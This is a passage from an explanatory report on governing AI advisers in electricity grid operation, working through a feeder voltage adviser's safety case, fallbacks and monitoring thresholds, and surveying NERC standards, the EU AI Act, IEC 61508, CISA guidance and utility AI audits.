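In the simulation, players without AI can only take small steps, so they can't quickly undo a large mistake by someone else, and their own mistakes are small enough for others to correct. RAND later described the result more loosely in an article for the public, saying that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves, but players in the simulation don't have to interpret each other's moves. The article also concludes that AI on the grid needs capable human oversight. That may be right, but the simulation doesn't test it, because no player reviews another's decision.

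The simulation is an exploratory working paper without formal peer review, and it could not fully reproduce the earlier model it is based on. Its payoffs include no line ratings or voltage limits, and it has no central operator who could coordinate several players after a mistake, as a transmission control room can. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much AI a real grid could accommodate. It does give a reason to limit the size of each automatic action, though the restricted runs show that too tight a limit can also worsen results.

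### When there is no time to ask

Human approval is possible only if the whole sequence fits into the time before damage or disconnection:

$$t_{data} + t_{check} + t_{decision} + t_{response} < t_{limit}$$

Suppose line A-B fails while A is producing 90 MW. Under the heating assumptions used earlier, line A-C passes its emergency temperature after about 15 minutes. A new state estimate takes up to a minute, and the power-flow check takes less than a second. If A can lower its output by 1 MW a minute, it needs five minutes to reach 85 MW. That leaves the operator about nine minutes to decide, which is enough to read the display and ask a colleague.

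If line B-C fails instead, computing the state estimate alone could take the minute or so available, so the load shedding has to be automatic.

Some disturbances are even faster. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres and other large computing loads. In some events, more than 1,000 MW of such load had disconnected within seconds, according to Cuthrell's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (2026). In a guideline the same month, NERC said such reductions leave operators little or no room to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026). An approval button would be useless at this speed, so any human involvement must come earlier, when engineers decide what the automatic system may do.

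One way to do this is to approve a narrow range of actions in advance instead of approving each one. On the three-bus network, engineers could let software set A anywhere between 75 and 85 MW, with B supplying the rest. Both ends of this range passed the earlier outage check, and every setting between them also passes. The permission would apply only while all three lines are in service, the load at C is between 150 and 155 MW, the reactive load there is within the range studied, the ratings are unchanged and the load-shedding scheme is working.

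Within this range, a bad choice by the software can waste money but can't overload the line, as long as the records are correct. At a load of 150 MW, the most expensive setting costs 300 euros an hour more than the cheapest. The operator no longer has to approve hundreds of small changes and can give more attention to proposals outside the range, such as 90 MW from A. Voltage settings and battery output also suit this kind of permission, because the software can easily reverse a small change. Opening a line or disconnecting customers is harder to undo, so the operator should approve each case when there is time.

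If the software stops and hands over control when conditions leave the envelope, the operator gets an unfamiliar problem with little time to understand it, perhaps after weeks of routine operation. The automatic system should instead move to a fallback that stays safe long enough for a person to take over. After the loss of A-B, for example, it could lower A towards 75 MW while the operator reads the new contingency results.

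## Making the safety case and meeting the rules

Before operators act on a learned system's advice, a utility has to decide whether the margins, checks and fallbacks around it are good enough together. Engineers justify that decision in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some binding rules limit how a grid may be operated, but hardly any limit how often a learned system may be wrong, so the utility has to choose an acceptable error rate itself.

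### A voltage adviser for one feeder

A feeder is a distribution line that leaves a substation and supplies customers along its length. Suppose a feeder starts at bus C of the three-bus network, where a regulator (a transformer with an adjustable ratio) sets the voltage at the head of the feeder. A solar plant connects at the far end. Once an hour, a learned adviser proposes a setting for the regulator, and an operator accepts or refuses it. The adviser keeps the voltage low when it can, because many devices use less power at lower voltage, and raises it when heavy load would pull the voltage at the far end below its limit.

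The regulator could also hold 1.00 pu all the time without an adviser. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, advises owners of critical infrastructure to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need. The utility should therefore estimate how much energy the adviser saves compared with a fixed setting.

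The approximation used earlier for a solar plant gives the voltage at the far end:

$$V_{end} \approx V_{set} + R\,P$$

where R is the feeder's resistance and P is the net power flowing from the far end towards the substation. P is positive in full sun and negative on a winter evening. Suppose it ranges from −2 to 2 pu, and the network records give a resistance of 0.0125 pu. The far end can then be up to 0.025 pu above or below the setting. With limits of 0.95 and 1.05 pu and a margin of 0.005 pu, the utility can permit settings from 0.98 to 1.02 pu.

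The table also shows what happens if the true resistance is 0.020 pu, the same 60% error as in the earlier solar example.

| Regulator setting (pu) | Far-end voltage, recorded resistance (pu) | Far-end voltage, true resistance (pu) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.955 to 1.005 | 0.94 to 1.02, below the limit in the evening |
| 1.00 | 0.975 to 1.025 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| 1.02 | 0.995 to 1.045 | 0.98 to 1.06, above the limit in full sun |

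### The top claim and its conditions

The top claim has to be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. For this feeder, the claim could be that at most one in 10,000 recommendations leads to a voltage outside 0.95 to 1.05 pu, and none to a voltage outside 0.94 to 1.06 pu. The adviser makes 8,760 recommendations a year, so the first part allows slightly less than one violation a year.

The claim holds only under stated conditions of use:

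- The feeder has its normal layout, and the regulator can hold its setting.
- The net flow at the far end is at most 2 pu in either direction.
- Meter readings from the far end are less than 15 minutes old.
- The pre-execution check and the fallback are both working.
- One operator handles at most ten feeders with such an adviser.

The last condition matters because a workload that is manageable in a trial can become impossible when the utility adds feeders. Ten feeders together produce a recommendation every six minutes, while 200 would produce one every 18 seconds. If any condition fails, the regulator returns to 1.00 pu.

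### Five sub-claims and their evidence

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The limits and network data are correct | Meter readings in full sun and on a winter evening, and a crew's survey of phases | Meters, network records |
| The adviser's output is bounded | Tests that software keeps every setting between 0.98 and 1.02 pu, plus replay and simulation | Network records |
| The check is independent | Separate code and access rights, and tests with deliberately wrong records | Meters, network records |
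| The fallback is available | A drill that cuts the regulator's connection to the control room | The regulator and its local controller |
| The operator can refuse | Simulator sessions with faulty recommendations, and the staffing plan | Meters, network records, display |

An error in the recorded resistance is easiest to detect when the flow is high. At an export of 2 pu, the true voltage rise is 0.015 pu more than the rise calculated from the records. At 0.1 pu, the difference is smaller than a meter error of 0.001 pu, so a test on a cloudy day, when solar export is low, is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

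Simple software can bound the output by changing any setting outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The limit on the size of a violation can therefore be established without proving anything about the neural network, and it still holds after retraining. It assumes that the true resistance is at most 60% above the recorded value. The claim about how often violations occur is harder to support because it would take about 30,000 independent recommendations without a violation, or more than three years of live operation. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from replay and simulation.

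As a fallback, the regulator's own controller can return to 1.00 pu if no approved setting arrives for 90 minutes. It doesn't need the control room or the communication link. At 1.00 pu, the feeder stays within its limits even if the true resistance is twice the recorded value, an error that would make the check unreliable.

A vendor can supply only part of this evidence. *SAFERai*, a project page from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), separates a vendor's evidence about its product from a utility's evidence about local permissions, procedures, training and monitoring. A product may be suitable in principle and still be unsafe in a particular control room. For the feeder, the vendor could show how accurately the adviser predicts voltages, but only the utility can show that its operators have time to refuse a recommendation.

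### Safeguards that fail together

Four of the five sub-claims rely on the network records, so multiplying their failure rates can give a misleading result. Suppose the adviser proposes an unsafe setting once in 100 recommendations, the check misses 2% of those, and the operator misses half of what remains. If these failures were independent, the rate of violations would be

$$0.01 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.0001$$

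or one in 10,000, exactly as claimed. Now suppose the records are wrong 5% of the time, and that the check and the operator then miss every unsafe setting. The rate becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0006$$

which is six times the claimed rate, even though each safeguard performs as before when the records are right. To lower it, the utility should measure the resistance.

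The advised action and the fallback also both depend on the regulator. If it jams at 1.02 pu, nobody can move it to 1.00 pu. The far-end voltage would still stay within its limits if the recorded resistance is correct, but with the higher resistance it would reach 1.06 pu in full sun. The operator therefore needs another remedy, such as telling the solar plant to reduce its output.

### What reopens approval

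Retraining changes the adviser but not the permitted range, the check or the fallback, so the utility can keep the evidence for those parts. It repeats only the tests of the adviser, including a period of silent running.

A new layout affects almost everything. If maintenance crews transfer a neighbouring solar plant to the feeder and the largest export rises from 2 to 3 pu, the highest permitted setting, according to the records, falls from 1.02 to 1.0075 pu. The fallback also becomes weaker, tolerating a resistance at most 33% above the recorded value.

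If the utility changes a rating or voltage limit, it has to recalculate the permitted range and repeat the adviser's tests before continuing. For example, narrowing the voltage band to 0.96–1.04 pu would reduce the permitted settings to 0.99–1.01 pu.

Other changes are less visible, such as a vendor's software update or a replaced meter. CISA suggests contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products and to report signs that a feature can give improper advice. Operators should also be able to disable these features. ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards. Its 2021 presentation, *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper*, lists model management and major upgrades or vendor changes among the areas where assessors found good practice.

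A rise in rejected recommendations should also reopen approval, because it may be the first sign of an unrecorded change. If the check normally rejects 2% of recommendations, it rejects about 13 of the 672 made in four weeks. The utility could start a review at 25, which is well above ordinary variation. It should also start one after four weeks with no rejections, since the check may have stopped working.

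### Monitoring and withdrawal

The most useful early warning is the gap between the predicted and measured voltage at the far end. With the 60% error in resistance, this gap reaches the 0.005 pu margin when export is about 0.7 pu. Even at the highest permitted setting, the voltage doesn't exceed its limit until export passes 1.5 pu. If solar output rises gradually, monitoring can reveal the error before any customer's voltage is too high.

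The utility should also record violations, rejections by the check, refusals by operators, how long operators take to decide, and the hours spent on the fallback. If operators never refuse a recommendation, the advice may be good or the operators may be inattentive, so the utility also needs results from the simulator sessions. CISA recommends recording the AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can reconstruct who did what.

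CISA also advises utilities to set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, but gives no values. For this feeder, software could withdraw the adviser and return the regulator to 1.00 pu when any of these occurs:

1. A voltage on the feeder goes outside 0.94 to 1.06 pu.
2. Two recommendations lead to voltage violations within 30 days.
3. The gap between predicted and measured voltage exceeds 0.005 pu in two consecutive readings.
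4. A test of the check or the fallback fails.

If the true violation rate were one in 10,000, two or more violations would occur by chance in only about 0.25% of 30-day periods. Withdrawing the adviser after a single violation would be too strict, since the top claim allows almost one a year. The adviser should be withdrawn without waiting for a manager's decision, but a person should have to approve its return, after someone has explained the cause and repeated the affected tests.

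### NERC's operating standards

North American transmission operators must keep their grids within limits whether a person or an AI system proposes an action. NERC's *TOP-001-6*, which took effect in the United States in April 2024, contains the main duties. Operators must carry out the 30-minute assessments mentioned earlier and start their operating plan when they find that the grid has exceeded a system operating limit. They may exceed limits that protect against instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages only for a set time, which NERC's definitions cap at 30 minutes.

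The standard also requires operators who disagree about a limit to use the most restrictive value. Under this rule, FirstEnergy would have had to use its neighbours' lower rating for the Sammis-Star line in 2003.

Under these rules, the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider area, prescribes the method that transmission operators use to set limits (NERC, 2021), so a learned system can't choose its own. The same document allows plans to include manual load shedding only after every other available adjustment. An assistant that recommends disconnecting customers would therefore have to show that redispatch and switching could not solve the problem.

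ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes the real-time assessment as a human judgement of what the state estimator and contingency analysis show. On this reading, a learned system could supply information for the assessment but not replace it. The duty to assess the grid continues even when the software fails. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments* covers how to do this after losing the whole energy management system, though it was written for an earlier version of the standard. ReliabilityFirst suggests deciding in advance when to switch to an alternative method, for example after 10 or 15 minutes, and practising it.

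The voltage adviser falls mostly outside these rules, which mainly require distribution companies to follow transmission operators' instructions unless doing so would violate safety or equipment requirements. In the United States, the usual 5% voltage band for customers comes from a separate standard, ANSI C84.1, which many states have adopted.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function.

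The voltage adviser is a borderline case. Its purpose is to save energy, so a developer could argue that it protects nothing, but a voltage that is far too high can damage customers' equipment. The limited range of settings makes such damage less likely, which strengthens the developer's argument. A learned program that replaced the pre-execution check would be much harder to exclude, because its purpose would be to prevent violations.

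Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, and backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways they can achieve robustness. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. The provider chooses the values, so a claim of one violation in 10,000 recommendations could fit the Act's structure but would not automatically satisfy it.

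Providers of AI systems for electricity supply may assess their own compliance without involving an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This gives providers a reason to specify in advance how they will retrain a model and which tests it must pass.

An amending law postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the Act's transitional rules, the duties will apply to most systems already on the market when they begin only if the system's design later changes significantly.

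### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Companies apply it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. It sets four safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a function that operates continuously must have fewer than 10<sup>−5</sup> dangerous failures an hour, or one in about 11 years. The limit at the highest level is 10<sup>−8</sup> an hour.

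The adviser's top claim allows one violation in 10,000 hours, ten times the maximum rate for the standard's lowest level. The comparison is rough because a slight overvoltage is not necessarily a dangerous failure. Still, it shows why the standard is difficult to apply to a learned component using test results alone. Demonstrating the lowest level at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure.

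Engineers normally calculate failure rates for random hardware faults. For software, the standard instead prescribes methods of design and testing, most of which assume that people can trace each requirement to a piece of code. Nobody can trace each requirement to specific weights in a neural network. The 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

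ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how to combine AI with functional safety. It classifies uses of AI by how much the AI can influence a safety function, and describes using a conventional component to supervise a learned one. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned specification with requirements, was still a draft in 2025. For the feeder, the practical approach would be to assign any safety function to the conventional check and the regulator's controller, and apply IEC 61508 to both.

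### Guidance and industry frameworks

Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends that utilities test AI on separate equipment first, limit its active control when no person is involved, and prepare a way to bypass or replace it. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They also note that current AI standards mostly suit office computing. The only numerical targets they give for an AI system, such as 25% less downtime, are in a fictional example about generator maintenance.

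Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) helps utilities judge possible uses of AI by the consequences of failure. In the first phase, a utility assesses the opportunity and the risk, and it can stop there before committing resources to detailed planning.

EPRI announced SAFERai.power, a more ambitious project for the electricity sector, on 6 August 2026. The American Public Power Association lists its three planned products:

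- a risk framework with failure modes, levels of autonomy and classes of use
- evidence packages, with templates for vendors and utilities
- an open-source tool for assessing particular uses

The evidence package for each important use would cover its purpose, data, limitations, test results, monitoring, incidents and reasons for reassessment. Much of this would also be in the feeder's safety case. EPRI also plans stronger safeguards as systems move from giving advice to acting alone, especially if they can send commands to equipment.

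In August 2026, EPRI described all three products as work in progress. The schedule puts version 1.0, which includes templates for safety and reliability cases, in months 13 to 18, and the full toolkit in 2028. If the months are counted from the announcement, version 1.0 would appear between August 2027 and early 2028.

The project has more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Most are utilities or technology companies that build or use the systems the framework will assess. They know the practical problems well, but they have an interest in requirements that their own systems can meet. Each organisation pays $15,000 to $40,000 a year and contributes about 80 hours of expert time.

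### New York's audit

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. The first reports are due within 60 days and further ones twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The commission will use the reports to decide what future regulation it needs.

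Utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures for AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare these with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The commission defines AI to include any machine-based system that makes recommendations affecting real environments, which would cover the voltage adviser. The commission's concerns include invented information, configuration errors and systems that fail outside familiar conditions.

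WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review. The review would include the level of human oversight for each system. Such inventories could show how many utilities already use learned systems to recommend grid actions, but they won't show how often the recommendations are unsafe unless regulators ask for that figure.

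### Which rules contain numbers

| Rule or guidance | Status | Numbers it sets | Maximum error rate for a learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's TOP-001-6 | Mandatory for transmission operators | An assessment every 30 minutes, and time limits for some violations | None |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 | None for accuracy | The provider sets and declares its own |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Dangerous failures per hour, for a whole safety function | None specific to learned software |
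| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advisory | None | None |
| CISA's guidance | Advisory | Only in a fictional example | None |
| SAFERai.power | In preparation | None published by August 2026 | None |
| New York's order | Mandatory for the state's utilities | Reporting deadlines | None |

None of these documents establishes whether one violation in 10,000 recommendations is acceptable, so the utility would have to justify that rate itself, for example by comparing it with how often the feeder's voltage leaves its band when the regulator simply holds 1.00 pu.
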